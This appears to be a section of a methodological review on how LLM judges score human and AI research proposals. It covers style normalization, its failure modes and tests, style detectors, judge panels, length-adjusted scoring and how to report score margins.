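The evidence for self-preference in scoring proposals is weak. *IdeaScientist*, which presents a system for generating proposals, tested five LLM judges on them. The researchers measured how much more each judge favoured systems from its own family than the other judges did, and they call the difference negligible for their main judge, Qwen3.6-27B. *FundingClaw* (2026), which presents a system for writing grant applications, reports a similar result. Three judges ranked applications written by three models in much the same order, and none systematically inflated its own model's scores.

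Neither result shows that judges treat human and AI authors equally, because AI systems wrote the proposals in both tests. If every judge added half a point to anything that sounded like AI, the bonus would cancel out when the researchers compared judges, and the measured self-preference would be zero.

### Perhaps the AI ideas are better

Higher scores for AI proposals don't prove bias, because those proposals may fit the rubric better. In Si and colleagues' studies, human experts who read ideas as proposals also scored the AI-generated ones higher for novelty and excitement, so an LLM judge that did the same would be agreeing with them.

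AI systems may also have learned what rubrics reward. *IdeaScientist* was trained partly on an LLM judge's ratings for qualities such as specificity and feasibility, and partly on how closely its output matched human research. Training raised its average novelty score by only 1.9 points out of 100 and its proposal quality by 0.4, so training explains little of this system's high scores. A system trained more heavily against one judge could gain much more.

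A proposal can fit the rubric better without being better research. In the execution study, the AI ideas lost their lead in novelty and excitement after researchers had carried them out. The experts' early scores may therefore have been reasonable assessments of the proposals but poor predictions of how the research would turn out. An LLM judge could make the same mistake without any bias towards AI style, so removing stylistic differences would not correct it.

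When a model only polishes a human paper, a better idea can't explain a higher score, because the idea stays the same. Better ideas or results could explain a higher score when a study compares complete AI papers with human ones, since the ideas, reported results and wording all differ.

### Separating the idea from the wording

A two-by-two experiment can separate the two explanations. It takes ideas from both humans and AI, and presents each idea once in human wording and once in AI wording. The scores below are invented.

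| | Human wording | AI wording |
|---|---|---|
| Human idea | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| AI idea | 5.8 | 6.3 |

A study that compared only ordinary human proposals with fully AI-generated ones would find a gap of 6.3 − 5.6 = 0.7 points but could not separate the effect of wording from the effect of ideas. In the full table, AI wording adds 0.3 points to human ideas and 0.5 to AI ideas, an average of 0.4. AI ideas score 0.2 points higher than human ideas in human wording and 0.4 higher in AI wording, an average of 0.3. The two averages add up to the 0.7-point gap. AI wording may help AI ideas more because a model words its own kind of idea more persuasively.

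The studies described above each compare two of these cells. The polishing and rewriting studies compare human ideas in human and AI wording. The main comparison in *LLM-REVal* is between human ideas in human wording and AI ideas in AI wording. The studies of research questions and of the 26 pairs of ideas compare human and AI ideas that are both in AI wording, although RQ-Bench also gives the AI side five attempts. None of these studies includes AI ideas in human wording.

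That missing cell is also the hardest to produce. A person who rewrites an AI proposal may repair a weak step without noticing, or leave out a detail that seems pointless. The list of claims used to check other rewrites would help catch these changes. Every text should also be rewritten exactly once, including the human ideas in human wording. The same people should reword both the human and the AI ideas, and the same model should produce the AI-worded versions of both.

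The experiment would measure the effect of wording much more precisely than that of the idea's source. Suppose it uses 50 human and 50 AI ideas, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and a judge with a noise level of 0.5 points. The wording comparison uses two versions of the same idea, so differences in quality cancel and the standard error is about 0.07 points. The source comparison uses different ideas, which raises the standard error to about 0.21 points. This experiment could detect a wording effect of 0.3 points but could easily miss an equally large difference between human and AI ideas.

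Human experts should score the same four versions without knowing the sources. If AI wording raises the judge's scores for novelty and feasibility but not the experts', the judge is probably biased. If the judge and the experts both score AI ideas higher regardless of wording, the ideas are at least more promising on paper, and researchers would have to carry out some of them to learn whether they are better.

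## Rewriting all proposals into one style before scoring

If a judge responds to wording, researchers can try to remove the differences in wording before it scores the proposals. In style normalization, a language model rewrites every proposal, whether from a person or an AI, in one style, and the judge scores only the rewritten versions. For research ideas, the practice goes back to the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, in which human experts scored ideas from people and from an AI system.

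### The procedure in the 2024 study

Si and colleagues first adapted a shared template from guidelines for grant applications. Its seven fields cover the title, the problem, why existing methods fall short, the new method, each step of the experiments, worked test cases and what to do if the method fails. The 49 human authors and the AI system received the same template and the same worked example. This encouraged them all to supply the same kinds of detail, so that none would look more competent just by choosing a fuller format.

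A language model then edited every idea. The researchers told it to change only wording and layout, replace informal phrases with vocabulary like the template's, and preserve the exact meaning. They also told it not to drop examples or bracketed clarifications, or rename any dataset or method.

Two of the instructions went beyond style. The model had to delete citations that consisted only of a number, and it had to change any version of Claude to Claude 3.5 and any version of LLaMA to LLaMA-3. The second change stops an outdated model name from making a proposal look old, but it also changes the research plan, since an author may have picked an older model for a reason.

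The first author then read every human proposal to confirm that the rewrite had kept its content. Losing a detail from an AI proposal would distort the comparison just as much, so anyone repeating the procedure should check the AI proposals too.

In a small test, experts trying to tell the normalized AI ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. But a test this small can't rule out a moderate ability to tell them apart. With 40 judgements, for example, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points.

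The experts may also have overlooked length as a usable clue. The AI ideas averaged 1,186 words and the human ideas 902, with standard deviations of 234 and 254. The rewriter had to keep all the content, so a similar gap probably remained after normalization. If lengths follow a normal distribution, labeling every proposal over 1,044 words as AI and the rest as human would be correct about 72% of the time. A judge could respond to length even if human readers didn't use it to guess the source.

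After normalization, the AI ideas still scored higher for novelty than the human ideas, at 5.64 against 4.84 on a ten-point scale, so informal human prose probably doesn't explain the gap. But nobody scored the original versions, so the study doesn't measure how much normalization changed the scores.

### Stricter and looser versions since then

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchStudio-Idea*, used LLM judges to compare ideas from four AI sources on 100 machine learning topics. They converted every idea into a title, a motivation of 259–330 words and a method of 449–866 words. This format controls length more tightly than the 2024 template did, but one method section can still be almost twice as long as another.

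They also required every method to include equations, with an explanation of each, so that the judge would not compare vague prose with precise formulas. But equations are part of a proposal's substance. A method that was only loosely worked out must now be stated as a formula, and the judge may give it credit for precision that the original idea lacked.

Zhao and colleagues' own system marks design choices that it has left for the author to settle. They deleted these notes before scoring, because no other source produced them and leaving them in would impose an "honesty tax". The concern is reasonable, since LLM judges often penalise caution. But the deletion also hid unfinished parts of the plan, and only their own system benefited. Asking every system to list its unresolved choices would have been fairer.

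*SGHA* (2026), which presents a system for finding research problems, takes the opposite approach to missing information. It puts every system's output into a common form and leaves any field that a system did not produce marked "not provided", so the judge can see what is missing. However, the pattern of empty fields may reveal which system produced the output, because the study's own system often supplies formal problem statements and assumptions, while competing systems more often supply motivations and evaluation plans.

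### What remains when the format is the same

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) is the largest comparison of human and AI ideas in a shared format. It started from 11,683 published papers, about half from machine learning conferences and half from *Nature Communications*, which covers the natural sciences. A language model rewrote each paper's main idea as a proposal with a motivation and a method. The researchers also identified a handful of earlier papers that had probably inspired each idea. Nine models then each read the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and proposed one new idea in the same format.

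GPT-5.4 mini sorted all the motivations into seven types and the methods into another seven. Whatever an idea's subject, its motivation type describes the kind of gap it addresses, and its method type describes the kind of contribution it makes. The table shows the two types with the largest differences.

| Type of idea | Field | Human ideas | Range across nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation: connect separate lines of work | All | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
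| | Machine learning | 14.0% | 58.7–82.3% |
| | *Nature Communications* | 10.2% | 24.3–54.2% |
| Method: combine or unify existing approaches | All | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| | Machine learning | 6.6% | 35.5–59.9% |
| | *Nature Communications* | 3.4% | 8.8–19.5% |

Human ideas changed one specific part of an existing method more often than model ideas did. In a closer analysis of two of the models, "replace" was the main operation in 9.1% of human ideas and 0.9% of model ideas, while "integrate" was the main operation in 2.4% of human ideas and 34.2% of model ideas.

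The task may explain some of this difference. The models had to find a gap across a small set of papers, which could lead them to connect those papers, and the human authors had no such assignment. Chen and colleagues tried a more neutral prompt, and the share of connecting motivations fell from 50% to 45% for Qwen3-8B but rose from 52% to 55% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But the neutral prompt still presented a set of papers and asked for gaps. Replacing the abstracts with summaries of the full papers raised the share for both models, as did letting them reason at length before answering.

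The two groups of ideas were also selected differently. Every human idea had passed peer review, while each model made a single attempt, so the groups might differ less in a real competition than they do here.

The classifications seem fairly reliable. On 150 ideas, GPT-5.4 mini agreed well with two of the researchers (kappa values of 0.84 and 0.81 for the two labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But the researchers had used the same 150 papers to refine the categories, so agreement on new papers could be lower.

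#### Detail

Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 mini rate, from 0 to 3, how precisely each idea identified the mechanism or obstacle it addressed. Human ideas averaged 2.56. Eight of the models had averages between 1.76 and 2.34, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly above the human average at 2.60. The comparison favours the human ideas because the people who wrote them had already finished the research and knew which details mattered.

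Proposals also differed in detail under the 2024 template. Although the template called for executable steps, reviewers often complained that AI ideas were vague about implementation, used unsuitable datasets or omitted important baselines.

#### Style and substance after normalization

Normalization can remove differences in tone, layout, informal phrasing and padding, and a word limit can reduce differences in length. But a rewriter can't make a vague plan detailed without inventing something, and it can't change the problem or the type of method without changing the idea. Researchers have to control those differences in other ways. For example, Si and colleagues generated an AI idea on each topic that a human author had chosen, so both groups covered the same topics in the same proportions.

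A judge that favours ideas connecting separate fields will therefore still favour many AI proposals after normalization. Chen and colleagues didn't score the ideas for quality, so their results don't show whether judges have this preference.

### Three faults and how to test for them

#### Filling gaps

Suppose an author writes only, "We will test whether text messages reduce missed visits at two clinics." A rewriter that has to fill in an experiment plan may produce, "We will randomly assign patients at two clinics to receive a text message or no message." The rewrite adds a comparison group that the author never proposed. Weak proposals gain the most from such additions because they have the most gaps.

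To test whether the rewriter fills in missing parts of a plan, a researcher can delete the comparison group from 50 complete proposals, normalize them and count how often a comparison group reappears. The judge should also score the complete and incomplete versions before and after normalization. If the deletion lowers a proposal's score by 1 point before normalization and only 0.3 afterwards, either the rewriter has restored the comparison group or the judge has become worse at detecting that it is missing. The count shows which is more likely. Marking missing fields as "not provided" should make such additions less common.

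#### Dropping qualifications

A rewrite can easily turn "We will recruit 800 patients if the second clinic agrees to take part" into "We will recruit 800 patients from two clinics," which is smoother but promises more. Since judges tend to penalise caution, the proposal's score may rise, and the researcher may mistake the rise for a successful correction of style bias.

Evaluators can test whether the rewrite drops conditions and limits by inserting known ones into a set of proposals and counting how many remain afterward. Restoring the missing ones and scoring the proposals again shows how much the omissions changed the scores. For real proposals, evaluators can use the lists of claims described earlier to find content that the rewrite added or left out.

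#### Giving every proposal the judge's preferred style

A rewriter may turn every proposal into the confident prose that the judge scores highly. If all scores rise by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but more proposals pass a fixed acceptance line. The researcher can detect a general rise by scoring a sample before and after rewriting, and then raise the line or choose a plainer target style.

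The more serious problem is that the rewriter may present some ideas more persuasively than others. Normalizing the same proposals with a second, unrelated model and comparing the winners will show how much the results depend on the rewriter. Running the normalized proposals through the original rewriter again is also useful. If this second pass changes scores by more than the noise floor, the first did not bring the proposals to a stable common style.

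Proposals could be rewritten in the plain style that Ji and colleagues used for research ideas. Annotators judged that 37 of 40 plain versions kept the scientific quality of the original. That is a good result for an experiment, but at the same failure rate, rewriting would change the scientific quality of about 75 proposals in a competition with 1,000.

### Can a classifier still guess the source?

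If normalization works, it should make human and AI proposals harder for a classifier to tell apart. *The Erosion of LLM Signatures* (2025) tested this by summarizing human and AI ideas, paraphrasing them in five successive stages, and checking whether their origin was still detectable.

A classifier that still guesses correctly may be using the idea instead of the wording. Chen and colleagues compare human and model ideas with the total variation distance,

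TVD = ½ Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|,

where P(c) and Q(c) are the shares of human and model ideas of type c. If half the ideas come from each source, a classifier that sees only an idea's type can be right at most (1 + TVD)/2 of the time. For the types of motivation, TVD ranged from 0.348 to 0.521 across the nine models. The source is therefore predictable with an accuracy of 67–76% from the type of motivation alone, even if every trace of style has gone.

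*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with proposals that people developed with either another person or an AI. Classifiers given the research question and the method detected some difference between the two groups but were far from reliable on individual proposals.

A better test keeps the ideas the same. The researcher uses a model to reword a set of human proposals, normalizes both versions, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If normalization works, the classifier should be close to 50% accurate on unseen proposals, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points for 400 test texts. Clearly higher accuracy means that normalization left traces of the earlier wording or that the first rewording changed some of the content.

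Even 50% accuracy wouldn't rule out the three faults. A rewriter that gave every proposal the same invented plan would defeat the classifier completely.

### Why a smaller AI advantage doesn't prove bias

In the following invented example, a judge scores 100 human and 100 AI proposals before and after normalization.

| | Human average | AI average | AI advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original versions | 5.60 | 5.90 | 0.30 |
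| Normalized versions | 5.80 | 5.95 | 0.15 |

The AI advantage has halved, but style could still account for all of the original advantage. Suppose that 60 of the human proposals and 90 of the AI ones have polished wording, that all 200 are equally good, and that the judge gives 6 to polished proposals and 5 to the rest. If normalization polishes half of the unpolished proposals in each group, 80 human and 95 AI proposals then receive a 6, which produces exactly the averages in the table.

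But a judge with no style bias could produce the same averages. Suppose instead that 60 of the human proposals and 90 of the AI ones have a comparison group, and that the judge scores those 6 and the rest 5. The rewriter invents a comparison group for half of the proposals that lack one. The judge was right to score the original human proposals lower, and normalization has hidden a real difference in quality.

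A third possibility is that normalized texts look so alike that the judge gives them more similar scores. If every score moves halfway towards 6, the averages again rise from 5.60 to 5.80 and from 5.90 to 5.95.

In general, let q be the part of the AI advantage that comes from substance and s the part that comes from style, and let q′ and s′ be the same parts after normalization. The advantage then shrinks by

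(q + s) − (q′ + s′) = (q − q′) + (s − s′).

The reduction measures the style bias removed only if q = q′, meaning that rewriting the proposals into one style changed neither their substance nor how the judge responds to that substance.

The tests above can separate the three explanations. If the rewriter invented comparison groups, checking against the lists of claims will reveal them, and the reduction will disappear once the researcher excludes the altered proposals. If the judge has compressed its scores, a planted flaw that used to lower a score by 1 point will lower it by only 0.5, even though the flaw is still in the text. If the check finds no new content and planted flaws lower scores as much as before, style bias is the most likely explanation.

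## Prompts, style detectors, panels and statistical adjustment

Rewriting every proposal into one style can change what its author proposed. Researchers can instead leave the text alone and change how the judge reads it or how its scores are used. Giving the judge a new instruction takes almost no effort. A style detector needs a second model, a panel requires several readings of each proposal, and a statistical adjustment is only reliable after researchers have scored many specially written versions of proposals.

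### Strict instructions

Li and colleagues had LLM reviewers score complete papers under a standard and a strict prompt. The strict prompt required concrete evidence for high ratings and instructed the reviewer not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Under it, the average rating of the rewritten papers fell from 6.30 to 4.93, and 95% of papers received lower ratings. The order of the papers changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between the two prompts.

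The strict prompt did not consistently make reviewers less sensitive to rhetoric. The gap between the scores of opposite versions is a better measure of this sensitivity than the average difference between a rewrite's score and the original's. That average was close to zero under both prompts (0.003 and 0.020), but it combines gains for the "positive" versions with losses for the "negative" ones, so it would stay near zero however sensitive the reviewers were.

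| Feature | Gap, standard prompt | Gap, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Novelty stance | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Scope framing | 0.42 | 0.43 |

On average, the gaps for evidence and novelty grew under the strict prompt, possibly because the standard prompt left some reviewers little room to give higher scores. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for example, gave an average score of 7.7 under the standard prompt and 6.5 under the strict one. The change in the gaps also varied by reviewer. With GPT-5.5's rewrites, the average gap across all six features shrank from 0.33 to 0.26 for Qwen 3.5 Flash but grew from 0.24 to 0.28 for GPT-5 mini.

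A strict prompt can therefore look successful because it lowers scores and makes reviews sound more demanding. To find out whether it reduces bias, a researcher has to score opposite versions of the same proposals under both prompts and compare the gaps. Adopting a stricter prompt also requires resetting the acceptance threshold, because a threshold of 6 that suited the old scores would reject many more proposals.

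### Asking the judge to think about style

Ji and colleagues gave judges of research ideas a more direct instruction to reason about the influence of style before scoring. Averaged over four general-purpose judges, SBI worsened slightly, rising from 0.566 to 0.581, while SRR rose from 0.504 to 0.551 and AWR from 0.554 to 0.571.

These small changes hide large ones in opposite directions. Averaged over the three literature conditions, Qwen3.5-27B's SRR rose from 0.46 to 0.73 and its AWR from 0.57 to 0.77, but its SBI also rose, from 0.28 to 0.46. Qwen3.5-4B got worse on all three measures, with its AWR falling from 0.90 to 0.77. An instruction that helps one judge can harm another, even within the same model family, so it needs retesting whenever the judge changes.

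### A detector that warns the judge

Ji and colleagues built SciStyleExtractor, a model separate from the judge that identifies style but neither scores nor rewrites the idea. It takes the text and any background literature and produces a signal with three parts: the type of style, how far the text departs from neutral presentation, and an instruction for the judge. For a padded proposal, the signal might label the style as verbose, describe the difference as one of presentation, and include an instruction not to reward the elaboration. The judge then scores the original proposal as usual, with this signal as additional input. The judge is "frozen", meaning that training the detector doesn't alter it.

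The detector is a Qwen3.5-4B model with a small set of added parameters, trained on 2,000 pairs for two rounds. It first learned from example signals. The researchers then used distillation, in which a "student" learns to reproduce a "teacher's" output. Here the teacher is a judge that receives an ideal style signal, and the student is a judge that receives the detector's signal. Training adjusts the detector to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their score distributions:

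KL(P_T ‖ P_S) = Σ P_T(y) × ln[P_T(y) / P_S(y)],

where P_T(y) and P_S(y) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give output y. Suppose the teacher gives a proposal 5 with probability 0.8 and 6 with probability 0.2, while the student gives each score half the time. The divergence is 0.19. If a better signal moves the student to 0.75 and 0.25, it falls to 0.007.

In a test with one judge, distillation lowered SBI only from 0.406 to 0.380 and left SRR almost unchanged, so the example signals probably account for most of the improvement.

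#### What the detector achieved

The table gives averages for the four general-purpose judges.

| Method | SBI (lower is better) | SRR (higher is better) | AWR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judging | 0.566 | 0.504 | 0.554 |
| Judge reasons about style | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.571 |
| Signal from an untrained LLM | 0.999 | 0.560 | 0.853 |
| Signal from the trained detector | 0.501 | 0.759 | 0.899 |

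The trained detector has the best average on every measure, but it didn't reduce sensitivity to style in every judge.

| Judge | SBI, direct | SBI, detector | SRR, direct | SRR, detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

With the detector, SBI fell for the two smaller judges and rose for the two larger ones. Excluding Llama-3.1-8B, the average SBI was slightly worse with the detector (0.46) than without it (0.43). The gain in SRR is more convincing because it appears in all four judges. Part of that gain may come from fewer ties, if the detector made judges spread their scores more widely. A wider spread would also raise SBI.

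The detector also couldn't rescue OpenReviewer from score collapse. With the fixed collection of papers, its SRR rose only from 0 to 0.02.

#### Over-correction

When an untrained LLM supplied the signal, Qwen3.5-4B favored the stronger idea in every adversarial comparison, for an AWR of 1.00, but its SRR fell from 0.80 to 0.50 and its SBI doubled from 0.64 to 1.28. The persuasive idea in an AWR pair is always the weak one, so a judge can get a perfect score by marking down all persuasive text without assessing the science. Together, the three results suggest that Qwen3.5-4B did something close to this.

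This also weakens the evidence from the trained detector's AWR of 0.899. To rule out a general penalty for persuasive wording, a test needs reversed pairs, with strong ideas in persuasive wording and weak ideas in plain wording. A judge that merely penalises persuasive wording should fail on these pairs, whereas one that scores substance should succeed on them as well as on the original pairs.

SRR could be inflated in a similar way. Ji and colleagues list the "Hollow", "Flawed" and "Enriched" versions among their single-style variants, although these differ in substance. If the detector learned them as style types, the judge could use its signal to identify the weaker idea.

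#### New styles

The published results don't show that the detector works on styles it hasn't seen, because the tests use the benchmark's own categories. DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the restyled versions, so the detector may have learned patterns specific to one model's rewriting. The benchmark also leaves out hedging. If the detector labels a hedged proposal "neutral", that label gives the judge no signal to correct its penalty for cautious wording.

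A fairer test would be to train the detector without one style, such as overconfidence, and then measure its effect on overconfident proposals. The test should also use new ideas, a second rewriting model and some ordinary human proposals. I expect partial transfer at best, because a detector trained on "visionary" wording may recognise other grand claims, but its training would not prepare it for unnecessary jargon.

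### Panels of several judges

A panel averages the scores of several judges. This helps when their errors are independent, but Baumann and colleagues found signs that AI reviewers' errors are not. On 60 complete papers, scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correlated at 0.49 with each other, while AI and human scores correlated at only 0.15.

Two human reviewers of the same paper agreed no better than the second figure, which makes that figure less serious. Their scores had a correlation of 0.14 in the sample and 0.18 across the whole conference. The first figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 0.27 to 0.66. It could also reflect two models that measure quality more consistently than people do, rather than a shared bias.

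Acceptance decisions offer a partial check on AI review scores. Among 8,015 papers with both human and AI-generated reviews, a randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average human score than a randomly chosen rejected one 82% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure for AI scores was 71%. But the people who made the decisions could see both kinds of review and may have trusted the human ones more. The figures were closer, at 80% for human scores and 75% for AI scores, among papers with at least two reviews of each kind. The AI scores evidently contain information about quality, but less than their agreement with one another suggests.

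The AI reviewers' written comments also overlap. Baumann and colleagues used embeddings to compare the weaknesses and questions in different reviews of the same paper. The average similarity was 0.84 for AI reviews and 0.66 for human ones. The AI reviewers shared one prompt, which explains some of the difference, but a second AI reviewer probably adds fewer new objections than a second person would.

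#### What averaging can and can't remove

Suppose two proposals are equally good, and every judge adds 0.3 points to the one with bolder wording. Each score also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging the scores of k judges reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.5/√k but leaves the 0.3-point bias unchanged.

| Judges | Shared bias | Noise in the average | Chance that the bolder proposal wins |
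|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 66% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 16 | 0.3 | 0.125 | 96% |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.05 | Over 99.9% |

A panel makes scores more repeatable, but if the judges share a bias, it also makes the unfair result more repeatable. The plainer proposal wins about a third of the time by luck with one judge, but almost never with 100.

Combining different models reduces bias only to the extent that their biases differ. The gaps that Li and colleagues reported for the six rhetorical features are averages across five reviewer models from four companies. Because averaging is linear, a panel that averaged those five models' scores would have had the same gaps, including more than half a point each for evidence framing and novelty stance.

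Panels also need a common scale. GPT-5.1 gave the 60 papers an average score of 7.3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave them 6.1, and human reviewers gave them 4.3. Averaging raw scores gives more influence to the judge whose scores vary most, and a missing score from a generous judge lowers a proposal's average. Converting each judge's scores to standard deviations from its own average avoids both problems, as long as every judge scores a similar mix of proposals.

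### Adjusting scores for length and style

Another approach is to estimate how much a feature raises scores and subtract that amount. The historical model is length-controlled AlpacaEval, a 2024 correction to a chatbot benchmark. In AlpacaEval, a GPT-4 judge compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline chatbot. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression to the judge's preferences:

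P(chatbot preferred) = logistic[A + φ × tanh(d/s) + D],

where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). A is the general difference between the two chatbots, d is the difference in length between their answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and D allows for the difficulty of the instruction. The tanh function levels off, so each extra sentence matters less as the difference grows. Setting d to zero then gives the preference expected at equal length.

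For example, if A and D are 0, φ is 0.6 and the chatbot's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the predicted preference is logistic(0.6 × 0.76) = 61%, since tanh(1) = 0.76. Without the length term, it is 50%.

The correction made the benchmark harder to manipulate. Before it, asking one GPT-4 model for concise or verbose answers moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%. After it, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with a large human-voted leaderboard also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for that improvement was weak (p = 0.07).

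Authors can also exploit a statistical correction for length. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that compared well with the baseline. The regression attributed the poor results to length, which raised the win rate from 3.7% before correction to 25.9% after it. Limiting the size of the length term reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

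#### Removing quality along with length

Longer answers may deserve higher scores because they contain more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) compared corrected win rates with human judgements of GPT-4 answers written under three instructions.

| Instruction | Human readers | Judge, uncorrected | Judge, length-controlled | Human readers, lengths matched |
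|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

The length-controlled rates estimate what would happen if the answers had equal lengths, so it is fairer to compare them with the last column, where people compared answers of similar length. They differed from those human rates by about 6, 2 and 10 percentage points. The 10-point difference is still a concern because it affected the answers written to be both longer and better. The length-controlled rates differed from the ordinary human rates by 24, 7 and 17 points, much more than the uncorrected rates did.

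The risk is greater for proposals. AlpacaEval has hundreds of answers from each chatbot, so the regression can separate a chatbot's general quality from the length of a particular answer. A research proposal is usually a single text, which doesn't allow that separation. Suppose a judge correctly gives a 6 to proposals with a complete plan, which average 900 words, and a 5 to incomplete ones, which average 600. A regression on length would estimate that 300 extra words add one point. Adjusting every score to a length of 750 words would then give both groups 5.5 and erase a real difference in quality.

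Researchers can avoid this by estimating the effect from rewrites instead of from ordinary proposals. If padded versions average 200 more words than their originals and score 0.2 points higher, with no change in substance, then

adjusted score = score − 0.001 × (words − average words).

A proposal that is 300 words longer than average loses 0.3 points. If padding has no effect on the judge, no proposal loses points, even if longer proposals tend to score higher. The same method works for hedges, novelty claims and other features that a program can count. Counts are unreliable for one-paragraph ideas, though, because a single extra "may" changes the rate a lot.

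An adjustment based on rewrites is more trustworthy but takes more work. Li and colleagues spent about $29,000 on model calls for their 4,200 papers, although short ideas would cost far less. To check an adjustment, researchers can apply it to new pairs of rewrites and to proposals with planted flaws. It should shrink the score gap between styles without changing the penalty for a flaw. If length is the only concern, it may be enough to compare only proposals of similar length or to set a narrow word limit.

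### How to report the scores

No correction tested so far justifies treating a difference of a tenth of a point as real, so a report should state how large a difference must be to count as real. The following procedure uses a judge that has a noise level of σ = 0.5 and reads each proposal four times.

1. Measure the noise floor by scoring a sample of proposals repeatedly with the same model, prompt and settings. The average of four readings has a standard deviation of 0.5/√4 = 0.25.
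2. Measure the remaining style gap by scoring opposite versions of the same proposals after all corrections. Report the signed gap and the share of ties. Suppose the gap is 0.3 points.
3. Treat two proposals as tied unless their scores differ by more than noise and style could explain. The 95% margin for noise is 1.96 × 0.25 × √2 = 0.69, so the threshold is about 1.0 point.
4. Send every proposal near the cut-off to human readers. For one proposal against a fixed line, the margin is 1.96 × 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.79 points.

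Two proposals can each tie with a third without tying with each other. With scores of 6.0, 6.8 and 7.6, the middle proposal ties with both of the others, but the highest beats the lowest. Publishing each score with its margin is therefore better than publishing a single ranked list.

The last step can take a lot of human work. If 1,000 proposals have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 point and 100 can advance, about 290 fall within 0.79 points of the cut-off. Increasing the number of readings of each proposal from four to sixteen would reduce that to about 200. Keeping four readings but eliminating the style gap would reduce it slightly more, to about 180.

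Human readers should see the original proposal but not the judge's score, which could influence them. Each proposal needs more than one reader. If individual reviewers' scores correlate at 0.18, as at ICLR, the averages from two separate groups of three reviewers would correlate at only about 0.40. Readers should also check a random sample of proposals far from the cut-off, because a judge can give a proposal the same badly wrong score every time.
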